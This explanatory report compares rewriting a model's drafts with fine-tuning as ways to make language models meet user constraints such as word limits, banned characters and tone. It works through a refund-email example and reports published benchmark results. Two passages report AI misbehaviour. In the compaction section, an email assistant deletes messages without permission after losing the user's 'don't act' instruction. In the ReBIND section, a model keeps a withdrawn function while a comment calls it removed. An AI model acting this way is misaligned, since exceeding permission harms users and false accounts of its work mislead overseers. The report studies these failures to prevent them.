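# Rewriting an AI model's answers to meet user constraints, compared with fine-tuning

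## User constraints and the two ways to enforce them

A user constraint is a condition that a user sets on a language model's answer, beyond the task itself. In the request "Summarise this contract in plain English, in at most 100 words", the task is to summarise the contract, and the plain English and the word limit are constraints. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually complete the task but often miss a constraint. The two main remedies are refinement and fine-tuning. Refinement corrects the model's answer without changing the model. A checker compares the first answer, the draft, with the user's constraints, and a model rewrites the draft where it falls short. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) so that more of its drafts meet the constraints.

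Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, estimated that 30% of real requests to AI assistants contain at least one constraint. Software developers also put constraints in the prompts their programs send to language models. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, collected 1,232 prompt templates with explicit output constraints from open-source programs, and the constraints made up 46.4% of the text on average.

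Take a support worker who asks a model to write to a customer about a late refund. The reply may have at most 80 words and no commas, must give the date 14 March, when the money is due, and should have a friendly tone. The model returns this draft:

> Hi there, thank you for your patience. I'm sorry that your refund is late, and I know how frustrating it is to wait for your own money. It's on its way and will reach your account by 14 March. You don't need to do anything before then. If it hasn't arrived by that date, you can reply to this email and I'll gladly look into it.

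The draft has 90 words and five commas, so it breaks two of the four constraints. It meets the other two because it includes the date and most readers would find its tone friendly.

### Constraints for programs, for judges and for whole conversations

A few lines of code can check three of the four conditions on the refund email. They count the words, look for commas and search for "14 March", and they give the same result every time. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces 58 types of constraint that a program can check, some of them unusual, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. These constraints are the basis of IFBench, a widely used test.

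No program can reliably measure whether an answer has a friendly tone, suits its intended audience, fits a persona or stays within a limit on topics, so a person or a second language model acting as a judge has to decide. Whether a constraint needs a judge depends partly on how the user words it. For example, a program can check "at most 80 words" by counting, but "keep it short" needs a judge.

How many constraints a program can check depends on who writes the requests. Mao and Chen cite a 2024 study of developers' prompts in which over 80% of output constraints were objectively verifiable, mostly required fields, formats, lengths and keywords. In real chat requests, by contrast, Ferraz and colleagues found that only 6.3% of constraints matched the 25 checkable types in IFEval, the 2023 test that made such constraints popular. Other programs may be able to check some of the rest, but the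 low match suggests that word counts and keywords alone are a poor way to judge a method.

Some constraints also apply to later answers. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) defines a persistent constraint as one that stays active across turns, is separable from the immediate task, can be satisfied by some acceptable answer at every turn, and binds only until the user changes or withdraws it. In the paper's example, "Find a Spanish restaurant" is a one-off request, while "for the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" is a persistent constraint. A program can check some persistent constraints, while others need a judge. If the support worker had opened the day with "no commas in any reply", code could still have checked each reply. The added difficulty is knowing which constraints still apply when the model writes its twentieth reply.

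### Why compliance falls as constraints add up

Suppose a request has six constraints and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that an answer meets all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

In 100 such requests, the model meets 540 of the 600 constraints, so its constraint-level compliance, the share of single constraints it meets, is 90%. Its instruction-level compliance, the share of requests in which it meets every constraint, is only 53%. For the refund draft, the two figures are 50% and zero. If a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, it meets all *k* of them with probability *p*ᵏ. At 90% per constraint, it would meet all the constraints in a ten-constraint request 35% of the time. To meet all six constraints in 90% of requests, it would have to meet each one about 98.3% of the time.

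Papers use "instruction" and "constraint" inconsistently when reporting scores. IFEval's "prompt-level" accuracy is the share of requests for which the answer meets every constraint, while its "instruction-level" accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) calls the first instruction accuracy and the second constraint accuracy, and this report does the same.

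The arithmetic assumes that constraints fail independently, and real failures come fairly close to that. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints at a time, from a pool of 36 types that programs could check. The average link between pairs of constraints was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that the two always fail together. The strongest links were mechanical, because an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

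Still, multiplying the average success rate by itself underestimates complete success when the average mixes strong and weak models. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models met 40.7% of single constraints and satisfied all eight in 5.7% of requests, but multiplying 40.7% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%. This is probably because strong models, and requests made up of easy constraints, account for most of the complete successes. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the worked example. On constraints that needed a judge, its 14 models met 90.6% of single items, with an average of 6.8 items per request. If the items were independent, about 51% of requests would be complete successes, but the models managed between 53.0% and 76.5%.

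It is less clear whether each constraint also becomes harder to meet when others are added. Vasileva found that each added constraint cut the average success rate on single constraints to 92.2% of its previous value. Xu and colleagues saw no such decline between one and three program-checked constraints, although the share of requests that met every constraint fell from 33.4% to 12.5%. A slow decline might not show over so short a range. Either way, compounding explains much of the drop in requests that meet every constraint, and the remedy is to reduce misses on single constraints, either by making the model miss fewer or by catching them afterwards.

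### How often the strongest models still fail

The best models have quickly improved at following short lists of constraints. When IFBench, a test with one or two constraints per request, appeared in July 2025, leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. Grok 4.3 now leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard for the test, with 83.3%, which is still a failure rate of about one in six.

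Success rates fall again when the list of constraints is longer or harder. GPT-5.5, by far the best of the models Vasileva tested, met 79.8% of individual constraints and met all the constraints in a request 64.2% of the time. With seven constraints, the rate for whole requests fell below half. Xu and colleagues took constraint types from IFBench, spread up to three of them over a conversation of four to ten user turns, and scored only the final answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of cases. The requests were hard but possible, since GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved each one at least once in eight attempts while the test was being built.

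Newer models show the same unevenness. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asked models to draft documents and varied which part of the document each constraint governed. With constraints on single sections, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.94 out of 1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88. With constraints on the whole answer, their scores dropped to 0.66 and 0.65, and even the best of the nine main models, Kimi K3, averaged 0.84. These scores are weighted averages over single constraints, so the share of documents with no faults must be lower. All four constraints on the refund email apply to the whole answer, which was the harder case in this test.

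Whether an answer meets the user's constraints can depend more on the request than on the model. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models about 480 requests in each of three families and checked every answer with a program. The table shows the share of first drafts that met all of a request's constraints.

| Model | Exact word count, with some required words | Required words, some in fixed positions | Sentence count, with banned words or sentence-length limits |
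|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 52.9% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 51.3% | 96.9% |

The results in the left-hand column are worse than they would be in everyday use, since few people need exactly 217 words, and any answer under 80 words meets a limit such as "at most 80". But they show how little control a strong model has over the length of a text it writes in one go.

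Evidence is mixed on whether models keep following constraints as a conversation goes on. Xu and colleagues found that, within ten turns, models kept early constraints as well as recent ones. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested constraints from real chats in 50-turn conversations and found that compliance fell steadily. It fell most when the user added constraints one by one. By the end of those conversations, fewer than 60% of the answers from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, met every constraint. That model is small and the other ten had open weights, so the results may be weak evidence about the strongest systems.

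Zhu and Yuan tested seven models in conversations of up to twelve turns and counted an answer as good only if it both followed the user's rule and did the current task. Scores ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the constraints that Xu and colleagues checked by program, so skill at one kind of constraint does not necessarily carry over to another. In 88.6% of the failures, the model broke the rule even though it could restate it correctly when asked, so a longer memory would not have helped much in those cases.

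The newest models in these tests are Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on IFBench have risen, so later models may well do better.

### Training the model to comply

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one of several ways to train a finished model further. Developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to make each word of a good answer more probable, given the request and the words before it. In the refund case, the good answers would be short, friendly emails without commas. The model learns by imitating them, with no indication of which features mattered.

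Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. It replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness, or rank, of 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. LoRA only determines which numbers change, so it works with any of the training methods described here.

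Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model so that the new version does not drift too far. Constraints make such pairs of answers easy to produce. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer the same requests, ran their checking programs on the answers, and paired an answer that met every constraint with one that broke at least one.

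Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need ready-made answers. The model writes a group of answers to each request (16 in the experiments of Pyatkin and colleagues), and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If a request has several constraints, the score is a weighted sum over them, so a refund email with the right length and date but two commas could still earn part of the reward. A friendly tone would earn nothing unless a judge also scored the answers. Goldstein and colleagues recount that early work on following instructions relied on SFT or human ratings, and that using checking programs as rewards is more recent.

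### Correcting the answer instead

Refinement took its present form in 2023 with Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues. One model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it over several rounds, with no additional training. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method from 2022, had already made a model criticise and revise its own answers, but it then used the revised answers as training data, so it combined refinement with fine-tuning. CRITIC, also from 2023, based the criticism on outside tools instead of the model's own assessment. DeCRIM, by Ferraz and colleagues, applied criticism and revision to lists of user constraints.

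Whether rewriting improves an answer can depend on where the criticism comes from. Jiang and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback. User constraints are easier, at least where a program can check them, because the program can give the rewriter a fact, such as "This email contains five commas", that shows what to change.

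Refinement is one of several methods that need no training. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods by whether they act before, while or after the model writes its answer.

A clearer prompt takes the least effort and can be tried before rewriting or fine-tuning. In *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) took requests with conditions buried in the text and added an explicit list of those conditions. Average compliance rose from about 82% to about 91.5% on two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. These figures probably overstate the gain somewhat, because the list restated the questions that the judge later used for grading. Other changes to the prompt help less. When Vasileva instructed three models to plan before answering, they could handle no more constraints than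 they could without planning.

Models can also reason at length before they answer. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.5 27B met every constraint in 37.6% of program-checked requests with its reasoning mode on, up from 22.3% with it off. Its answers grew from about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) to well over 5,000. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model uses the extra tokens to plan around the constraints and check its work, which would amount to refining its answer before giving it.

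Constrained decoding limits what the model can write as it writes. A model produces text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities, and software can set some of those probabilities to zero. If it does so for every token that contains a comma, the refund email cannot contain one. Constrained decoding cannot guarantee friendliness in the same way, because friendliness is not a property of any single token. Many of these methods also need access to the model's internals, as Pan and colleagues note, so they cannot be used with most closed commercial models.

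Repeated sampling produces several complete answers, and a checker keeps one that passes. If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of five should succeed 83% of the time. In practice, a model that fails a request once tends to fail it again. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each request, and the success rate rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by more than 50.

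Refinement should do better than answering again from scratch because it starts from the faults in the first answer, but those faults have to be known. When Vasileva showed three models their own answers and told them to check and revise, without a list of the constraints they had broken, Claude 4.7 Opus gained nothing, GPT-5.5 gained 3.7 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 11.5.

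## Turning the user's requests into a structured list

Refinement starts by turning the user's messages into a list of separate constraints, because a checker needs something to compare the draft with. A system can also put this list in the prompt before the model writes the first draft, which prevents some failures.

### Splitting a request into single constraints

A language model usually splits the request into parts. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, includes a prompt that separates a request into the task, the constraints and any material the user supplies. In the refund case, the task is to write to the customer, the material is the background to the late payment, and the constraints are the word limit, the ban on commas, the date and the friendly tone. A second prompt sorts the constraints into those a program can check and those that need a judge.

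Deciding how finely to split the request is harder. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses an extraction prompt that requires indivisible constraints, while the prompt in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* keeps a requirement with several conditions whole. Suppose the support worker had asked for an email that ends with a question of at most ten words. If the list split this into "ends with a question" and "contains a question of at most ten words", an email with a short question in the middle and a long one at the end would pass both checks without meeting the request.

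Splitting a request into separate constraints helps when its parts are independent. In one example from Purpura and colleagues, a request for ten hotel reviews from ten different customers became one constraint on the number of reviews and another on the customers. This split and two similar ones raised the prompt's average compliance score by 12.5 points out of 100.

The way a list divides constraints also affects scores. The refund draft meets two of its four constraints, or 50%. If the list split the date constraint into "mentions 14 March" and "says the money will arrive by then", the same draft would meet three of five, or 60%. Constraint-level compliance therefore compares systems fairly only if they use the same list.

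### What each entry records

An entry needs more than the wording of the constraint. Suppose the support worker sets the word limit, the comma rule and the tone for all of the day's emails, and the date for the refund email only. The list then looks like this:

| Constraint | Check | Set by | Applies to | Priority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | Program counts the words | User, message 1 | All emails today | Required | In force |
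| No commas | Program searches for commas | User, message 1 | All emails today | Required | In force |
| Gives the date 14 March | Program searches for "14 March" | User, message 1 | Refund email | Required | In force |
| Friendly tone | Judge answers "Would most customers find this email friendly?" | User, message 1 | All emails today | Preferred | In force |

"Set by" shows who may change a constraint, and "applies to" shows when it expires. Priority matters when two constraints conflict. The tone is marked only as "preferred" because the worker wrote that the email *should* be friendly, while the other three conditions were firm.

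Many programming tools already store users' rules, but as plain text. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, proposed four requirements for a better list:

- A constraint goes on the list when the user confirms that an answer satisfies it.
- Each entry comes with its check.
- The system reports later violations in terms of something the user can see.
- The user can edit the list and see when each entry dates from.

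Sato compared these requirements with the documentation of two research prototypes and ten commercial mechanisms, including the instruction files of Claude Code and Copilot. None met all four, and the commercial ones neither paired rules with checks nor reported violations.

The requirements are untested. Sato derived them from public accounts of people building software with AI, some of whom saw a corrected fault return in a later version. In Sato's short trials with two current models, the models lost no constraints in the 23 conversations that could be judged, so the problem may be less common than the accounts suggest. Waiting for confirmation of each constraint would also leave the list empty when the model writes its first draft, so a system that refines drafts would have to enter each constraint immediately and mark it as unconfirmed.

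### When the user changes the rules

The support worker next asks for an email about a lost parcel and adds, "From now on you can use up to 120 words. Commas are fine again. Sign off as 'The Support Team'." These instructions change the word limit, remove the ban on commas and add a constraint on the sign-off.

| Constraint | Status before the message | Status after the message |
|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | In force | Replaced |
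| At most 120 words | Not on the list | In force |
| No commas | In force | Withdrawn |
| Gives the date 14 March | In force | Lapsed with the refund email |
| Friendly tone | In force | In force |
| Signs off as "The Support Team" | Not on the list | In force |

The comma rule stays on the list so that a checker can detect whether the model still obeys it. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) defines two measures. Persistence is the share of the constraints in force that an answer meets, and relapse is the share of the withdrawn or replaced constraints that it still meets. Suppose the parcel email is friendly and 100 words long but has no commas and no sign-off. It meets two of the three constraints in force, so persistence is 67%. It also obeys one of the two old rules, the ban on commas, so relapse is 50%.

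An answer can also meet an old rule by accident. A short email may have no commas because it needs none. Varshney and Yadav therefore count a withdrawn constraint only if the model would meet it at most 10% of the time without being asked. In their tests, fewer than 5% of ordinary answers had no commas, so a comma-free answer counted as relapse once the user had withdrawn the rule. But about 94% of ordinary answers avoided a banned word, so the researchers left banned words out of the measure. They also ignore cases where the new rule implies the old one. If the worker had cut the limit from 80 words to 60, every email that met the new limit would also have met the old one.

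Small models do badly on both measures. In Varshney and Yadav's conversations, Llama 3.1 8B met 89% of the constraints in force at the first turn but only 65% of those in force at the eighth, and its relapse rate was 11%. Instructing the model to write out its own list before each answer lowered average persistence from 79% to 59% and raised relapse to 16%. Its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time, so a model of this size needs a separate system to keep the list.

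### Preventing violations or reporting them

In *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether an external list can stop relapse. Zhu's system, ReBIND, keeps a ledger in which each entry holds the constraint, the wording shown to the model, a checking program and a history. When the user withdraws a constraint, ReBIND marks its entry with a "tombstone". The constraint no longer applies, but the record stays, so a program can still check for the old behaviour.

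Before the model answers, ReBIND compiles the ledger into a short prompt that replaces the conversation. This prompt contains the task and a numbered list of the constraints still in force, and leaves out the withdrawn ones.

The test used 67 short Python programming problems. In each conversation, the user asked for several extra functions and later withdrew one request. The model relapsed if its final code still contained the unwanted function. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the relapse rate rose from 1.1% with two extra functions to 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. In one case, the model defined the unwanted function and described it as removed in a comment.

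Zhu then compared ways of using the ledger, with the same model, checks, and limit of 4,000 tokens and three attempts per task. Each row of the table covers 402 runs.

| Use of the ledger | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| None: the checker does not know what the user has withdrawn | 25.0% |
| Afterwards: the system reports violations and the model tries again | 2.5% |
| Beforehand: the system compiles the list into the prompt | 0.0% |

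Reporting violations removed nine-tenths of the relapses, so most of the benefit came from knowing which rule the user had withdrawn. Compiling the list beforehand removed the rest and used 398 extra tokens per task. An accurate list is therefore useful at either stage, but having it beforehand also avoided the failed attempt. After a violation, the model saw the report but not its previous code, so it had to start again instead of revising a draft. The experiment therefore doesn't quite compare preventing violations with rewriting.

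In a separate experiment, compiling also raised the share of answers that a program could not read as code from 0.2% to 6.0%, and lowered task scores by 3.4 points. Even if every unreadable answer had counted as a relapse, compiling would still have led to fewer relapses.

In the same experiment, Zhu tested a simpler remedy by adding a single sentence to the original conversation. Without it, the relapse rate was 13.5%. A reminder that the user had withdrawn the request cut the rate to 8.7%, and a reminder that also gave a positive instruction, to keep the code lean and define no other functions, cut it to 4.7%. An irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference. However, Varshney and Yadav found that a reminder that named withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading nearly tripled relapse in Llama 3.1 8B.

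ReBIND's perfect score comes from a narrow test of one small model, one programming language and one artificial kind of request. The scripts contained only user messages, so the model had no earlier answers of its own to imitate. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, did not relapse in about 600 runs each, even without the compiled list.

Varshney and Yadav had less success with a list of active rules for formatting chat answers. On their main test, the list raised persistence from 80% to 88%, but relapse stayed about the same, at 13.0% without the list and 14.8% with it. ReBIND may have done better because it replaced the whole conversation, so the prompt no longer contained the withdrawn request.

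For constraints that stay in force, preventing violations also accounts for much of the improvement. Zhu and Yuan put the current constraint at the top of every prompt, reworded it so a program could check it, and allowed up to two retries if the answer failed the check. At the twelfth turn, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 54.0% to 78.4%. Across the models they tried, they attribute 62% of the recovered compliance to repeating the constraint, 14% to the rewording, and 24% to the checks and retries.

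The list has to be up to date. When Zhu and Yuan changed or withdrew a rule during a conversation, the seven models they tested followed the old rule in one of 35 cases. With an outdated list in the prompt, the models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases. With an updated list, they never did. Strong models seldom return to an old rule when they have no list, so for them an outdated list could cause more of these errors than a list prevents.

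### Keeping constraints when a conversation is summarised

When a conversation approaches the limit of how much text a model can read at once, many systems replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that these summaries often keep the task but lose the user's constraints.

In one experiment, a user asked an email assistant to suggest messages to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The assistant, which ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b, deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, the step that replaces the conversation history with a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number fell to 13. A model can therefore violate a constraint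 even when it is in the context, so listing the constraints does not replace checking that the model followed them.

Wang and colleagues then planted constraints in conversations of about 100,000 tokens and checked whether the summaries kept them. They built the hardest conversations by joining real ChatGPT exchanges from the WildChat collection. With a general summary prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 1.3% of the constraints and Qwen3-30B kept 3.3%. When explicitly told to preserve every lasting constraint, they still kept only 24.8% and 37.6%.

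A separate extractor kept 90.3%. It is a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list outside the conversation. It also receives the assistant's previous message, to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the existing list, to avoid duplicates. It adds an instruction only if the instruction would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later. After compaction, the system attaches the list to the summary.

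Attaching the list raised compliance on WildChat from 53.9% to 93.4%. The test offered two possible answers, so the first figure is barely better than guessing. The extractor kept 93.7% of constraints in sessions with tools and 95.1% in long research sessions.

The extractor probably succeeds because it only has to find constraints in one message at a time, while the summarising model has to reduce the whole conversation to less than a hundredth of its length. But the test made extraction easier than it would often be in practice. The planted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which made their scope obvious, and the user never withdrew them. The extractor can only add entries, so it would need a way to change and remove them before it could maintain the support worker's list.

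### Rewriting the constraints instead of the answer

If a model keeps missing a constraint, the constraint's wording may be the cause. Purpura and colleagues built a workflow that rewrites the list of constraints in the prompt without changing the task. A model writes three answers, and a judge scores them on each constraint from 0 to 10. A planning model uses the scores to propose rephrasing, splitting, merging or reordering constraints. An editing model makes the changes, and the cycle repeats up to five times. The workflow stops early if every constraint gets full marks or two cycles bring no improvement.

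About half the prompts already had perfect scores. For Mixtral 8x7B, the workflow improved 41% of all prompts and raised average compliance by 5.4 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it improved 35% and raised average compliance by 4.6 points. Rephrasing was by far the most common change, and the planner never merged constraints.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. The workflow tries several versions of the list and keeps the one that scores best with the same judge that guided the changes, so some of the chosen versions may have scored best by chance. The judge agreed with two human annotators about 80% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 96% of the time.

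The process also requires many calls to a 70-billion-parameter model, which would be excessive for one refund email. It makes more sense for a prompt that a company sends thousands of times, because the company runs the search once and every later answer can benefit.

### Vague and implied constraints

Rephrasing a vague constraint can make it easier to follow and check. In one of Purpura and colleagues' examples, a fitness challenge "simple enough for everyone" became one with a manageable duration, an accessible activity and minimal requirements. Compliance rose by 5 points. In the refund case, "friendly tone" could become "greets the customer, apologises once and offers help".

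A more precise constraint may not be what the user meant. Another prompt called for a text that used "odd-numbered sentences". The workflow rewrote this as a demand for sentences numbered 1, 3, 5 and so on, with no even-numbered ones, but the user may have wanted an odd total number of sentences. Together with one other change, this rewrite raised the compliance score by 36.7 points. ReBIND's ledger offers some protection because it keeps the original constraint unchanged, separate from the reworded version shown to the model. A judge can then compare the answer with the user's own words.

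Implied constraints carry a similar risk. A customer who writes to a support worker in French probably wants a French reply, even without asking for one. The extraction prompt in *IFDECORATOR* covers only explicit constraints, while the one in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* includes implied ones. If the list omits an implied constraint, a bad draft can pass, but a wrong guess can lead the rewriter to spoil a good one. A reasonable compromise is to mark implied constraints as inferred and give them a low priority until the user confirms them, and to do the same with preferences taken from a user profile.

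### Conflicting constraints

Two constraints conflict if no answer can satisfy both. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of "Respond in English" and "Respond in French". Its method for building test cases excludes constraints that are too vague to have a clear opposite. Vague constraints in a structured list are also hard to check for conflicts. A program can detect that "at most 80 words" and "at least 100 words" are incompatible, but only a judge could decide whether "friendly" conflicts with "formal".

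If constraints in different messages conflict, the later one usually replaces the earlier one, as the 120-word limit replaced the 80-word limit. Message order doesn't help when the conflict is within a single request. *ConInstruct* (2025), a test built from such requests, distinguishes three responses: the model answers without acknowledging the conflict, asks the user to clarify, or resolves the conflict itself and then answers. Asking is safest when the choice matters, but it takes the user's time. For a minor conflict, the model can choose and explain its choice.

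Some constraints are possible but hard to satisfy together, such as a limit of 80 words and a full explanation of the refund process. For these cases, *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints* has a model write an extra instruction of at most two sentences that suggests a compromise without adding new constraints. For the refund email, the instruction might be "Give each step of the process in one short sentence".

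Conflicts between users' and developers' instructions require a rule about whose take priority. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks developers' instructions above users', although developers can let users change some of them. Suppose the company that built the support tool requires every email to end with "If you have any questions, please contact us." That sentence contains a comma, so it conflicts with the worker's original ban on commas.

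A record of who set each constraint lets the system keep the company's required sentence, apply the comma rule to the rest of the email and tell the worker about the exception. Without that record, the checker would report the comma in the company's sentence, and the rewriter might delete the sentence. The checker would then report it missing, and the rewriter might put it back.

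## Checking the first answer against the list

A program, a separate judge or the model that wrote the draft can check the draft against each entry in the list. Any fault the checker misses stays in the answer, and if it reports a fault that isn't there, the rewriter may spoil a good answer by trying to fix it.

### Choosing a checker for each constraint

A program is the best checker for any constraint that code can test. *VerIF* (2025) compared programs with a judge, the open model QwQ-32B, on five common kinds of constraint. The judge was more accurate on style and content, while the programs were more accurate on length, format and keywords, partly because language models count badly. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the number of words in a text instead of counting them.

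A language model can write the checking program when the request arrives. In Su and colleagues' system, NSVIF, a model lists and sorts the constraints. It then writes a short Python program for each constraint that code can check and a judging prompt for each of the others. A logic solver combines the results, so the system can handle requests such as "use either a table or a list".

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 English texts with two to ten constraints each. Of these, 391 met every constraint and 429 broke at least one. GPT-4.1, judging each text as a whole, passed 347 of the 429 faulty texts. NSVIF, using the same model, passed only 23. A version of NSVIF that used a judge for every constraint passed 81, so both splitting the request into constraints and running programs helped.

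In the 23 remaining misses, GPT-4.1 altered the text while passing it to the checking program, so the program checked a corrected version. Ordinary code that passes on the text unchanged would avoid this.

Small models are less suited to writing their own checks. With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF rejected about three-quarters of the good texts. The model put constraints in the wrong category for 508 of the 820 requests. For example, it checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

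Programs can also raise false alarms when they apply rules too literally. Vasileva audited 30 checking programs and found that the most common cause of wrong verdicts was a note the model had added to its answer. For example, a model would avoid the letter *j* throughout its answer, then fail because it added "Note: I avoided the letter 'j'". Such a note does break the rule if the user receives it, but the rewriter only has to delete it. Other false alarms came from formatting symbols and from numbered lists, where a program mistook the full stop after "1" for the end of a sentence. Ten of the 30 programs made no errors.

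Either a separate judge or the model that wrote the draft can check tone, persona and other constraints that depend on meaning. Using the same model is convenient, but whatever led it to break a constraint may also lead it to miss the violation.

### Checking the refund email

Here is the refund draft again, now with its two closing sentences, which bring it to 90 words and five commas:

> Hi there, thank you for your patience. I'm sorry that your refund is late, and I know how frustrating it is to wait for your own money. It's on its way and will reach your account by 14 March. You don't need to do anything before then. If it hasn't arrived by that date, you can reply to this email and I'll gladly look into it. Once again, I'm sorry for the trouble this has caused you. Thank you for being a customer, and enjoy the rest of the week.

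Three programs and one judge produce this report:

| Constraint | Checker | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | Program | Not met | 90 words, 10 too many |
| No commas | Program | Not met | Five commas, after "there", "late", "date", "again" and "customer" |
| Gives the date 14 March | Program | Met | "14 March" appears in the third sentence |
| Friendly tone | Judge | Met | Greets the customer, apologises and offers help |

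The rewriter can use the evidence column to see what to fix. In a small test, Su and colleagues had GPT-4.1 retry nine requests it had failed. When the feedback named the broken constraint and explained how the text broke it, GPT-4.1 passed all nine in fewer than five attempts each. When the feedback said only that the text had failed, GPT-4.1 still failed three requests after 15 attempts.

The rows marked "met" also show the rewriter what to keep. But the program checks only the wording of the date, so it would also pass "We can't promise that your refund will arrive by 14 March" and would reject "March 14". If the meaning matters, a judge should check that the email gives 14 March as the date the refund is due.

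### When one round of rewriting helps

A round consists of one check and one rewrite. Whether it raises compliance depends on how often the checker is right and what the rewriter does with its report. Call a draft good if it meets every constraint and bad if it breaks at least one. Five numbers then describe a round:

- *p* is the share of drafts that are good.
- *r* is the share of bad drafts that the checker flags.
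- *f* is the share of good drafts that the checker flags by mistake.
- *q* is the share of flagged bad drafts that the rewriter repairs.
- *b* is the share of flagged good drafts that the rewriter breaks.

A good draft stays good unless the checker flags it and the rewriter breaks it. A bad draft becomes good only if the checker flags it and the rewriter repairs it. The share of good answers after one round is therefore

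*p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*rq*.

Suppose the checker flags 60% of bad drafts and 20% of good ones, and the rewriter fixes half of the flagged bad drafts and breaks a tenth of the flagged good ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts from a weaker model and 1,000 from a stronger one.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts at the start | 750 | 950 |
| Bad drafts flagged | 150 | 30 |
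| Bad drafts repaired | 75 | 15 |
| Good drafts flagged | 150 | 190 |
| Good drafts broken | 15 | 19 |
| Good answers at the end | 810 | 946 |

The same checker and rewriter raise compliance from 75% to 81% for the weaker model and lower it from 95% to 94.6% for the stronger one. A round helps only if it repairs more drafts than it breaks, so *p* must be below *rq*/(*rq* + *fb*). With these numbers, the limit is 0.3/0.32, or 93.75%.

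For a strong model, false alarms can do more harm than missed faults, because many of its drafts are already good and a needless rewrite can spoil them. A checker that never raises a false alarm cannot lower compliance, even if it misses many faults. This is another reason to use programs as checkers, and it suggests that a system for a strong model should rewrite only when the checker can identify a specific fault.

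Long lists make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of the constraints that a draft meets, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 17% of drafts that meet all six constraints on a list.

The table compares real checkers, using values of *r* and *f* measured from Su and colleagues' counts. It assumes the same rewriter, which repairs half of the bad drafts it receives and breaks a tenth of the good ones.

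| Checker, all using GPT-4.1 | Bad drafts flagged | Good drafts flagged | Compliance after one round, from 75% | Compliance after one round, from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 19% | 0.5% | 77.4% | 95.4% |
| Judge with an optimised reasoning prompt | 90% | 44% | 83.0% | 93.1% |
| Three judging roles that debate | 73% | 15% | 82.9% | 95.4% |
| NSVIF | 95% | 5% | 86.5% | 96.9% |

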